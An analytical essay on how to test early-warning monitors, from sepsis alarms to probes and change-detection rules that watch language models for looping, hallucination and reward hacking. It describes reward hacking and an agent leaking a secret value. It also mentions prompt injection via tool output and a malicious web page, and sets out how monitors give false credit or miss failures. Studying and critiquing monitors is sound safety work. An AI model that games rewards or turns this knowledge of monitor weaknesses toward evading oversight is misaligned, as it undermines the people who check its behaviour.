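*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports the sepsis test described earlier, which checked whether a model made by the software company Epic predicts sepsis or only picks up that doctors already suspect it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, where the study took place, a score of 6 or more raises an alert.

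The researchers had records of 77,582 hospital stays, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The researchers took the first such order as the sign that doctors had recognised the problem, and scored the model three times with different cut-offs.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Detection rate | Precision |
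|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A precision of 5% is no better than picking patients at random, since about 5% of stays involved sepsis.

This drop doesn't prove that the model relied on doctors' suspicions, because prediction is also harder with less data. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore divided the cases into five groups by the amount of data. The model did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap was smaller where there was more data.

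They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Much of the decline seems to come from sepsis being harder to predict before treatment, and the extra 0.06 is a better indication of how much Epic's model depended on doctors' orders. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had studied the model in different clinical workflows and published on its benefits for patients. But a model could help patients without detecting sepsis before doctors do, for example by prompting doctors to act sooner on a suspicion.

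Yang and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary data leakage, where a model uses something that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. A blood-culture order does exist when the model uses it, so checking timestamps won't reveal the problem. But the order will be missing when a warning would help most, before anybody has noticed anything. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models given only administrative data and staff activity performed nearly as well as published models that used full medical records. Removing the orders may not be enough, because a worried doctor also measures vital signs more often.

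For the updated version of Epic's model mentioned earlier, a similar cut-off lowered the AUROC only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

A monitor for an AI agent could have the same fault if it reads messages from a user who has already noticed a mistake, or the log of another safety system that has already intervened. Its alarms might then come before the recorded failure without giving anyone new information.

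### Controls, step by step

No single comparison rules out all of these explanations, but the following six cover most of them.

The first baseline should be random alarms at the same false-alarm budget. They set the chance level and show how much response length can distort a test. If every token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm, a healthy 500-token response raises one about 5% of the time, and a looping 4,096-token response about 34% of the time. In PREWARN, random alarms reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 only because looping responses are longer.

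The probes should also be compared with a rule that uses only response length or elapsed time. PREWARN's only rule of this kind fires at the token limit, so it is easy to beat at early warning. A stronger baseline would fire at the length that only 5% of healthy responses reach. It would stay within the false-alarm budget and warn of every loop that started later. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after a healthy response would have ended, so this baseline might do well. Without it, we can't tell how much the probes add to what length or time alone can predict.

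A validation should then measure how often the monitor flags text long before the onset. Two of PREWARN's simple baselines measure how repetitive the text has been over the last 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. On nearly every comparison, both flagged a larger share of the 256 tokens before the onset than the frozen probes did, and on that figure alone they would look like good warning monitors. But they flagged earlier text at no less than 60% of that rate, and their typical first alarm came after the loop had begun. A response that repeats itself from the start will set off such a rule whether or not a loop is near.

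Healthy cases also need to match the failing ones on elapsed time, so that a looping response at token 1,500 is compared with healthy responses still running at token 1,500. De Negri and colleagues found that every probe flagged more tokens the longer a healthy response ran. On Apertus, long before the loop began, the adapted probes still flagged more of a looping response than they did of healthy responses at any point in the first 2,048 tokens. Length is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation there. On Llama, healthy responses reached the same level of flagging if they ran long enough, so length may explain much of the early flagging.

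Timing could also have affected the sepsis results. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay its highest score up to the cut-off. If the period before the cut-off was the whole stay for patients without sepsis, they had far more chances to reach a high score, which could help push an AUROC below 0.5.

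After the cases are matched, scoring only the data from before the onset stops a monitor from getting credit for recognising a failure that is already visible. Yang and colleagues point out that trimming the data this way also changes which cases remain and how common failures are among them. Comparing two monitors on the same trimmed data is therefore safer than comparing one monitor before and after trimming.

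Training on data from after the onset can also affect the result, because a probe may mostly learn what a loop looks like. De Negri and colleagues trained some of the Apertus probes on looping responses only up to the onset. The best of these came first in 67% of flagged loops, about the same as the 66% for the probe they selected. The early alarms on Apertus therefore don't depend on training with text from after the onset, although length or the type of prompt could still account for some of them.

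Finally, a validation should compare the monitor with a strong alternative that has the same information at the same moment. The best of PREWARN's six simple baselines came first in 30% of flagged loops on Apertus, 36% on Llama and 20% on Mistral, barely better than random alarms. But these baselines are untrained, fixed formulas. A model computes its activations from the text so far, so a good enough reader of that text could in principle make the same prediction. A fairer comparison would be with a text classifier trained on the same examples, or with a second language model that reads the unfinished response. Probes might still be preferable because they take less compute, but that is a different advantage from earlier warning.

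An alarm can also be compared with human reviewers. Yang and colleagues propose showing reviewers a patient's record as it stood at a series of fixed times, without revealing what happened next, and asking whether it already shows a clinically meaningful change. The change became recognisable between the last "no" and the first "yes". An alarm at or before the last "no" is a forecast, and an alarm between the two could be either a forecast or recognition. An alarm after the first "yes" is recognition, though it may still come before the doctors act. The same method would work for a language model if reviewers read the response up to token 600, then 700, then 800.

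### Full credit for one late hit

Scoring rules can hide whether an alarm predicted a failure or only recognised it. An example comes from anomaly detection, which looks for unusual stretches in sensor readings and other time series. According to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), Xu and colleagues introduced a rule called point adjustment in 2018. If a detector flags any moment of an anomaly, the rule treats the whole anomaly as detected, because one alert is supposed to be enough to make a person look at the problem.

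The effect on the results can be very large. In the worked example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series*, point adjustment raises the F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85. F1 combines precision and the detection rate, here counted moment by moment, as

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

The rule also gives no extra credit for an earlier hit. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives the example of a seven-step anomaly. A detector that flags the first three steps and another that flags the fourth to sixth both get a perfect adjusted detection rate.

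Point adjustment can give a high score to a detector that guesses. Suppose a record of 1,000 steps contains an anomaly lasting 200 steps, and a detector flags each step at random with a probability of 1%. It has an 87% chance of flagging at least one step of the anomaly. If it does, point adjustment counts all 200 steps as detected, against about 8 false flags elsewhere, which gives an F1 of 0.98. Without the adjustment, the detector would have about 2 correct flags out of 10 and an F1 of 0.02. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that random scores beat the leading methods on most benchmark datasets after point adjustment, and did worst without it.

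*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes three proposed repairs. The first counts an anomaly as detected only if the detector flags it within the first few steps, the second requires the detector to flag some minimum share of the anomaly, and the third gives credit only from the first hit onwards. The first and third reward faster detection, but all three still count an alarm before the anomaly as a false positive, so a successful early warning would lower a monitor's score.

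Some of the newer measures can also mislead when someone tries many detectors and reports only the best. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested these measures with random detectors on six benchmarks. In a single run, random detectors rarely came close to the best real detector on any benchmark. But when Lyu kept the best of several random attempts, three attempts were enough to fool one measure on a quarter of the data series, and about nine to eleven were enough to fool measures related to AUROC. Anyone who tries many monitors should therefore choose between them on separate data before the final test, as De Negri and colleagues did with their training variants.

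Scoring a language model's response by its highest token score gives the same undeserved credit, without any formal adjustment.

### A monitor for reward hacking

A model reward hacks when it games the measure of success instead of doing the task, for example by stuffing an answer with keywords that a grader looks for. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) reports that signs of reward hacking often emerge early in a model's reasoning, and presents its monitor as an earlier signal than checks on the output. However, the study's design can't show that the signal precedes the behaviour.

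The study used two versions of each of three models, one trained further on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. Linear classifiers then learned to tell from the activations which version had produced a token. The monitor averages the classifiers' scores over all the tokens in the reasoning, or over the whole answer if the model doesn't reason first, and labels the response a hack if the average is at least 0.5.

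The training labels are the main difficulty. Every token from the reward-hacking version is labelled "hack", including tokens that come before any hacking and tokens in responses with no hacking. A classifier can therefore give a high score from the first token by recognising which version of the model is running. Such a score could help find a badly trained model, but it is weak evidence of when a particular response goes wrong.

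Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, which the classifiers had not seen. They compared its labels with GPT-4o's labels for the finished answers. The F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, so the two often agreed. But a monitor can get a high F1 score without much skill when most responses are hacks. If 80% were hacks, labelling every response a hack would give an F1 score of 0.89.

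The timing results also varied between models. Scores on Llama were high early in the reasoning and then fell, while scores on Qwen rose towards the end. Neither pattern shows whether the signal came before the hacking, because nobody marked where the hacking began. The comparison with output checks is also uneven, because GPT-4o saw only finished answers. A text monitor reading the unfinished reasoning might have raised an alarm just as soon.

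When a model reasons before it answers, the monitor can still flag a bad answer at the end of the reasoning, before the user sees it. An operator could then withhold the answer, even if the decision to game the task came much earlier.

Most of the same data could be reused to test whether the alarm comes before the failure. Annotators would mark the first sentence in which a response games its task. The researchers would set an alarm threshold on the token scores using honest responses from a mixed model, then check whether the first alarm in hacked responses from the same model comes before the marked sentence. Because one model would produce both kinds of response, the monitor could no longer succeed just by recognising which model was running.

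## How early can any monitor warn?

A monitor can't report a change before it happens, and it usually needs several readings afterwards to tell the change from noise. Statisticians have studied how short this wait can be since the 1950s, in a field called quickest change detection. Their results also show that an early warning is possible only if something inside the system changes long enough before the failure for the monitor to detect it.

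Imagine a monitor that takes one reading per token. Up to some unknown token, the readings follow one probability distribution, p₀, and from then on they follow another, p₁. A detection rule receives the readings one at a time and has to report the switch quickly without raising many false alarms. Two quantities describe how well it does:

- The average run length to false alarm is the average number of readings before an alarm when nothing ever changes. The operator chooses a minimum for it, γ. If γ is 10,000, false alarms come no more than about once every 10,000 healthy tokens.
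- The expected delay is the average number of readings from the change to the alarm. It depends on when the change comes and on the readings before it, so theorists usually quote a worst case. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes two versions. Gary Lorden's assumes the least favourable moment and the least favourable earlier readings, while Moshe Pollak's assumes the least favourable moment but averages over the earlier readings.

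### CUSUM, step by step

The classic rule is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up the evidence for a change and starts again from zero whenever the total turns negative:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln[p₁(x) / p₀(x)]),

where x is the reading at token t. The logarithm is positive if the reading is more likely after the change than before it, and negative if it is less likely. The alarm comes when S reaches a threshold h.

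Suppose a probe's score is high on 10% of tokens in normal text and on 50% of tokens after a change. A high score then adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 to the sum, and a low score adds ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. In this invented sequence, the change comes at token 7 and the threshold is 4.61.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | low | low | high | low | low | low | high | low | high | high | low | high |
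| S | 0 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 2.63 | 4.24 | 3.65 | 5.26 |

The high score at token 3 was a fluke, and the next three low scores cancelled it. After the change, high scores came often enough to push the sum over the threshold at token 12, a delay of 5 tokens.

Without the reset at zero, the sum would fall by about 0.37 per token in normal text. After 1,000 normal tokens it would be near −370, and it would take more than 700 tokens of changed text to bring it back to zero. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) explains this problem in general terms. The problem is also why theorists look at the worst-case delay. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), which uses CUSUM in physics, notes that a rule without the reset can have an infinite average run length and a very short delay when the change comes immediately,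 yet an infinite worst-case delay.

The threshold in the example is ln(100). *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves that a threshold of h gives an average run length of at least e^h, so the example's threshold keeps false alarms to at most about one per 100 normal tokens.

### Lorden's bound

In 1971, Lorden proved a limit on how fast any such rule can be. If the average run length is at least γ, and γ is large, then

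expected delay ≥ about ln(γ) / D.

D measures how much evidence of a change each reading provides, on average, after the change has happened. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)] over readings from p₁, measured in nats. In the example, D is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or 0.51 nats per token. A rule needs about ln(γ) nats before it can raise an alarm and still meet the false-alarm limit. With γ at 100, that takes 4.61/0.51, or about 9 tokens, so the 5-token delay in the table was shorter than we should usually expect.

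Making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. Raising γ from 100 to 10,000 doubles the delay to 18 tokens. A weak signal lengthens it far more. If the probe's score were high at 20% of tokens after the change instead of 50%, D would drop to 0.044 and the delay at γ = 100 would be about 100 tokens.

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that CUSUM reaches Lorden's limit as γ grows, and that George Moustakides later proved it exactly optimal under Lorden's definition of delay. But CUSUM needs the true p₀ and p₁, which nobody knows for a language model, so engineers have to estimate them from examples.

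### The delay in catching hallucinations

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies this theory to language models that make things up. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The test set has 2,700 responses, of which 943 contain a hallucination. The onset is the first marked token. At each token, the detectors use 33 features, including statistics of the text and the probabilities that the model gave its tokens.

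Itkin estimated D at about 3.5 nats, which puts the floor at γ = 100 at ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The detectors were much slower:

| Detector, at γ = 100 | Onsets caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Nonlinear classifier | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens, while the two classifiers judge each token separately. Even the fastest detector would often be too late, because the hallucinated passages average only about 11 tokens.

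The 11.5-token delay covers only the 24% of onsets that the detector caught. Itkin also averaged over all the responses with hallucinations, counting each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the response, which gives an average of 56 to 66 tokens. The shorter figure can make a detector that catches only obvious hallucinations look better than it is. The longer figure comes mostly from misses, so it depends heavily on the length of the responses. The share of onsets caught is more informative than either figure, and the plain nonlinear classifier caught the largest share.

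Itkin also counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. The responses average about 120 tokens, so at γ = 100 even a healthy response would raise about one false alarm on average. Some of the misses are therefore probably false alarms that came before the onset. A genuine early warning would also count as a miss, so the study measures only detection.

Most of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens comes from the quality of the score. The recurrent network extracts only 0.78 nats per token from features that supposedly carry 3.5, which implies a delay of 5.9 tokens by Lorden's formula. The remaining factor of two arises because the network's scores are strongly correlated from one token to the next, which makes the formula inaccurate. Rescaling the scores can't help, because it leaves the evidence per token unchanged. Itkin also tried adding a feature that compares the response with five new ones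 from the same model. The feature carried new information, but the retrained detector was no faster.

The floor is only a rough estimate. The theory treats each token's features as independent of other tokens' features, but several features summarise a stretch of text, so neighbouring tokens partly repeat the same evidence and the true floor is probably higher. The estimate of D also assumes that each feature follows a bell curve and ignores relations between features, though a method without these assumptions gave similar values of 2.8 for D and 1.6 tokens for the floor. Lorden's formula holds for very large γ, and the value used here, 100, is small.

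The theory may also be wrong to treat every token after the onset as equally good evidence. Itkin cites a finding by Snel and colleagues that the first token of a hallucination is much easier to detect than the rest, with an AUROC near 0.8 for the first token and near 0.5 for the others. If so, a detector that misses the first token gains little by waiting. The floor also applies only to these 33 features. A probe on the model's activations might get more evidence per token and so have a lower floor.

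### From detection delay to lead time

However low the floor, a detector that responds to the failure itself can't give a positive lead. To warn early, a monitor has to detect a precursor. If the precursor begins at time c, the alarm comes at time a and the failure begins at time o, then

lead time = o − a = (o − c) − (a − c).

The first bracket is the gap between the precursor and the onset, and the second is the detection delay. Lorden's bound applies to the delay, so the expected lead can't be much more than the gap minus ln(γ)/D. (This is a worst-case limit, and individual alarms can be luckier.)

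Suppose the probe in the CUSUM example responds to a precursor, and the operator allows one false alarm per 10,000 tokens. The alarm then comes about 18 tokens after the precursor begins. If the precursor begins 100 tokens before the failure, the alarm comes about 82 tokens before the failure. If it begins only 10 tokens before, the alarm comes about 8 tokens after the failure, even though the precursor is real and the probe makes the best possible use of it.

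The gap must also leave time to act. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) tests alarms for disruptions, when the plasma in a fusion reactor suddenly becomes unstable. It requires most alarms to come at least 40 milliseconds before the disruption because the protective systems need that long. For a language model, suppose the gap is 100 tokens and an automatic stop takes 20. The monitor then has 80 tokens to collect 9.2 nats of evidence, so its signal must average at least 0.115 nats per token.

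If nothing measurable changes before the onset, the gap is zero and no monitor can warn reliably, however good its classifier. Up to the onset, the monitor's readings have the same distribution in a run that will fail as in one that won't, so an alarm before the onset is exactly as likely as a false alarm in a healthy run of the same length. With γ at 10,000 and an onset at token 1,000, that chance is roughly 10%. If an operator lowered the threshold until half of such failures raised an alarm in time, half of the healthy responses that reached token 1,000 would also have raised one by then.

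Without a precursor, a monitor can still sort responses by risk, as a probe that reads only the prompt does. A precursor may also exist in a signal that the monitor doesn't read. De Negri and colleagues' frozen probe found no usable precursor on Mistral, but a different measurement might find one.

A precursor can also appear too late to be useful. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe could identify which of an agent's calls was about to leak a secret value, but it couldn't warn several rounds ahead. During training, a fast alarm may add nothing if the damage is visible just as soon by other means. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes a monitor that raised an alarm within 10 to 60 steps of a harmful change to the training, but with no useful lead over an ordinary measure of the model's errors on held-out text.

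### Reasoning that never finishes

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, sometimes for thousands of tokens. If attempts that end in failure looked different from the start, a monitor could warn long before the answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) looks for such a difference in a model with 7 billion parameters. The model was given 200 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, with a limit of 10,000 tokens for each. It never finished its reasoning on 76 of them, and it answered 6.6% of those correctly, compared with 90.3% of the others.

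The researchers trained probes to predict whether the reasoning would finish, using the activations at one early token. At token 50, the probe's AUROC was 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a classifier that used only visible signs, such as repetition and the model's uncertainty. The study's abstract highlights 0.608, but that figure is from token 150 and is the best result among the model's 28 layers. The probe's advantage over the classifier, averaged over nine positions between tokens 50 and 300, could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.063).

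An AUROC of 0.615 is of little practical use. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 11% of the attempts that later fail. The AUROC may also be inflated, because the researchers replaced any value below 0.5 with one minus that value. They tested on groups of about 40 problems, and in groups that small, chance can move an uninformative probe's AUROC about 0.1 away from 0.5. If they made the replacement separately for each group, such a probe would average roughly 0.58.

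Problem difficulty is a better predictor. AIME problems get harder from number 1 to number 15. In an earlier run of the same 200 problems, 41 of the 87 unfinished attempts were on problems 11 to 15, compared with 18 of the 113 finished ones. A rule that flagged those five problem numbers would have had an AUROC of 0.66. Ordinary requests have no problem number, but the comparison suggests that the probe may have detected some of the difficulty and little else.

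Oladri and colleagues point out that an alarm at token 50 could come 4,000 to 9,000 tokens before the failure becomes obvious. However, the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.62 from token 50 to token 300 instead of rising, so the probe at best sorted attempts by risk and gave no sign of an approaching failure. The failures may also partly reflect the researchers' decision to have the model always choose its most probable next token, which its developer advises against because it can cause repetition.

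Other studies report much better early predictions, but of a different outcome: whether the model's final answer will be correct. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that a probe could predict this with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The problems varied widely in difficulty, and the paper attributes part of the result to that variation. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe that read activations from the first 48 tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a simple classifier that read the prompt and the same tokens. Only 45 of the 412 answers in that test were wrong.

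A fairer test would compare failed and successful attempts at the same problem, as *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) does, so that difficulty is the same for both. Until someone does this for unfinished reasoning, it is hard to say whether these failures have an early precursor or just happen more often on hard problems.

### Critical slowing down

Researchers in ecology and climate science have proposed a general warning sign called critical slowing down. In theory, any system that drifts slowly towards a certain kind of tipping point should take longer to recover from small disturbances as it gets closer. The system is like a ball in a bowl, nudged by small random pushes. When the bowl is deep, the ball rolls back quickly. As the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return, and eventually it rolls out.

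A simple equation shows what an observer would measure:

dX = r(θ − X)dt + σdB.

X is the state of the system, θ is its resting point, r is how fast it recovers, and σdB is the random pushes. The variance of X settles at σ²/(2r), and its autocorrelation, the correlation between two readings a time Δ apart, is exp(−rΔ). If r falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the correlation between readings one unit of time apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Both should therefore increase as recovery slows before the tipping point.

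The increase may not be detectable in time. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) measured the error rates of detection on three datasets: a simulated population under growing pressure, a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters drove towards a crash, and an ice-core record of the end of an ice age. For each dataset, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point, then simulated 500 series from each model. They tested each series for a rising trend in variance, setting the threshold so that 5% of the stable series gave false alarms.

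| Data | Readings per series | Collapses caught by rising variance | Collapses caught by comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

On the water fleas and the ice core, alarms based on rising variance did no better than random alarms, which would catch 5% of the collapses. Catching 90% would have meant false alarms in 81% of the stable series for the water fleas and 93% for the ice core. Comparing how well the two fitted models explain the data worked better, but the artificial series came from those same models, so the results are a best case. An operator who doesn't know how a system fails couldn't expect to do as well.

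### Looking only at systems that collapsed

Much of the evidence for these warning signs came from historical collapses. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings argue that studying systems chosen because they collapsed makes the signs look more reliable than they are. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by arguing that a defendant who matches the evidence is probably guilty because an innocent person would be unlikely to match it. Similarly, even if a warning sign is likely to appear before a collapse, a system that shows the sign isn't necessarily likely to collapse.

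To demonstrate the problem, they simulated populations under constant conditions. Nothing was pushing these populations towards a tipping point, but 266 of them died out by chance. The researchers then examined the period just before each collapse, as someone studying historical records would. Many of these populations showed rising variance or autocorrelation, noticeably more than populations in general did. A population can collapse by chance only if it takes many steps in the same direction in quick succession, which temporarily raises both measures.

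Although these populations did collapse, Boettiger and Hastings argue that a collapse was still unlikely at the moment of the forecast, since most populations that stray that far recover. A monitor that raised an alarm each time would therefore be wrong in most cases. Researchers would miss the same kind of false alarm in language models if they looked for unstable activations only in responses that went on to loop.

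Rising variance can mislead in other ways. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* notes that the transition itself raises the variance and autocorrelation, so a measurement window that runs past the onset can show a "warning" even if none came before it. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, report classes of systems that always show the signs but never reach a tipping point. Conversely, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, says that no warning signs should precede a collapse caused by a sudden large shock. Such a shock leaves no gap between precursor and onset in the earlier formula.

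### Predicting ice without it

A failure can be predictable even when the system shows no critical slowing down. The road-icing study by Yi and Seo compared 2,427 occasions when ice formed with times when it didn't. Trends in the variance and autocorrelation of the road's surface temperature were no better than guessing at distinguishing the two, with AUROCs of 0.488 and 0.513. The result was almost the same for 3,091 occasions at 127 other weather stations.

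This null result could mean that the method was too weak, so Yi and Seo also tried it on artificial data in which the recovery rate did fall. The AUROCs were 0.618 and 0.636 when the autocorrelation rose by 0.045 over 12 hours, but close to 0.5 when it rose by only 0.01. A substantial slowing is therefore unlikely, but the study can't rule out a slight one.

A model based on the weather did predict the ice, with an AUROC of 0.885 three hours ahead and 0.817 twelve hours ahead. It used the current road temperature and humidity, the change in temperature over the last hour and a record of recent cold and damp. Yi and Seo conclude that changing weather pushes the road into freezing conditions, without any gradual loss of stability in the road surface. An AI agent could fail in a similar way if a malicious web page diverts it from its task. Its activations might look normal until it reads the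 page, so a monitor that checked incoming pages would have more time to warn than one that read only the activations.

Even with a longer gap, lead time trades off against false alarms. With a threshold that caught 80% of the icing within a six-hour horizon, the model gave a median lead of 246 minutes and 3.57 false alarms per station per day. Adding weather data from the surrounding area cut the false alarms to 1.17 but shortened the median lead to 203 minutes.

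## How should false alarms be counted and bounded?

We need to know the unit of a false-alarm rate to interpret it. Yi and Seo counted false alarms per weather station per day, epilepsy researchers count them per hour, and De Negri and colleagues counted the share of healthy responses that raised one. False alarms interrupt tasks or take up reviewers' time, so the rate should use the unit in which they affect the operator, which we call the alarm unit. Most monitors produce a new score at every token or step, so a rate that looks low per step can be very high per task.

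### From one check to a whole task

Suppose a monitor checks an agent before each tool call and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy checks. If the false alarms are independent, a healthy task with n checks finishes without an alarm with probability 0.95^n, so the false-alarm rate per task is 1 − 0.95^n.

| Checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy tasks with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

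False alarms within a task are rarely independent, because a task that looks odd at one step often looks odd at the next. Gao gives limits that hold for any kind of dependence. If every check has a false-alarm rate of p, then

p ≤ false-alarm rate per task ≤ min(1, np).

The share of healthy tasks that raise at least one false alarm is lowest when the same few tasks raise an alarm at every check, and highest when no task raises more than one. With ten checks at a 5% false-alarm rate each, that share could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and more data on single checks would not narrow the range. An engineer who knows only the rate per check can stay within a per-task limit by dividing it by the number of checks. For example, a rate of 0.5% per check keeps the rate for a ten-check task within 5%, however the alarms are related. Setting the threshold from each healthy task's highest score across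 its checks is usually better, because those scores already reflect the dependence between checks.

By the same arithmetic, monitors that check every token need an even lower false-alarm rate. In Itkin's study of hallucinations, limiting false alarms to one per 100 healthy responses would require a rate of roughly one per 10,000 tokens, a hundred times lower than the detectors' actual rate.

Sometimes it isn't obvious what counts as one task. In the test with malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, Gao treats ten attempts at the same task as one unit, to represent systems that retry. Gao also regrouped the data into units of one, three, five and ten attempts and set a new threshold each time. At a 5% false-alarm budget, a monitor that read only visible information detected 36% of unsafe cases with one attempt per unit, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. This is probably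 because the highest of ten harmless scores tends to be higher than a single one, which raises the threshold. These rates are rough because they come from 14 to 38 unsafe cases, but they show that a result for ten attempts doesn't apply to a system that tries once.

### Continuous streams

Even a rate per task or per hour can underestimate false alarms if the test data come as short, pre-cut episodes. *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* (Wu, Der and Keogh, 2021) makes this criticism of research on identifying a pattern in a signal from its opening part. The standard datasets in that field contain recordings of equal length, roughly aligned in time, each containing one of the patterns of interest. A classifier trained on recordings of the words "cat" and "dog" can learn to tell them apart from the first sounds. In ordinary speech, it would also react to "cattle", "catalogue"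 and "dogmatic", and to unrelated sounds that happen to look similar, but the test data would contain none of these.

Wu and colleagues inserted recordings of people either pointing a finger or drawing a gun between long stretches of random signal, then ran an existing classifier on the result. It raised thousands of false alarms for every correct one. The exact ratio doesn't matter much, because random signal is a poor substitute for real human movement, but accuracy on the original recordings did not reveal the problem.

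Wu and colleagues also found that the standard datasets use future information. They rescale each recording by its own average and spread, which can't be computed until the recording ends. When Wu and colleagues shifted each test recording slightly up or down, the accuracy of six published methods fell from 87–95% to 59–71%. A monitor for language models would have the same fault if it compared each token's score with the average over the whole response.

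In their reply, *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021) accept that this leak affects some methods and recommend dropping the rescaled datasets. They argue that a few hand-picked words don't prove a general rule, and that a good classifier would learn that "cat" is ambiguous and wait for more data. That is fair, but the classifier can learn this only if its training data include words like "cattle". They also list continuous data streams as an open problem, so their reply doesn't answer the objection about false alarms between episodes. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024) still reported in *Early Classification of Time Series* that the field had no shared protocol for comparing methods.

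Testing a monitor on separate episodes is reasonable when the system itself marks where each one starts and ends, as with a language model's response or a check that runs only before a payment. Suppose instead that an agent works all day without such boundaries, and an engineer tests its monitor on five-minute excerpts. If the monitor raises an alarm on 5% of the healthy excerpts, the operator should expect about 14 false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. This holds even if ordinary hours are no harder than the excerpts. Itkin avoided part of this problem by joining the healthy responses end to end and counting alarms along the whole stream. For a long-running agent, the best test data would be long, unedited recordings of normal work.

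### Setting the threshold

The engineer should choose the alarm unit and the false-alarm budget before looking at any results. The engineer should then set the threshold on separate calibration data and leave it unchanged during the test.

If researchers set the threshold on the test data, the false-alarm rate there will match the budget exactly, because they chose the threshold to make it match. Adjusting the monitor after a test and then repeating the test causes the same problem to a lesser degree. To guard against both, Gao recorded a digital fingerprint of each threshold before the test, used each set of test runs once, and did not replace runs that crashed.

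Datasets also have to be split by alarm unit, so that the same unit doesn't appear in both training and test data. In one published dataset that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, 52 of them in the part Gao used for calibration. Gao repeated the analysis on the 762 new requests. Detection at the 5% budget was 71%, compared with 72% on the full set, so the overlap made little difference in this case.

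### Guarantees on average and with stated confidence

A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on the calibration data may give 3% or 8% on new data by chance. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to allow for this. Both count alarms per output, so one high score anywhere in an output flags all of it.

The simpler rule belongs to a family of methods called conformal calibration. If A of n healthy calibration outputs raise an alarm at some threshold, the rule picks the lowest threshold for which

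(A + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget.

With 19 healthy outputs and a 5% budget, A has to be zero, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If a new healthy output comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest and raising a false alarm.

However, this 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, and the operator has only one. The true rate for that set will exceed 5% if none of its 19 outputs is among the highest-scoring 5% of healthy outputs, which has a probability of 0.95^19, or 38%. There is a 14% chance that the true rate exceeds 10%.

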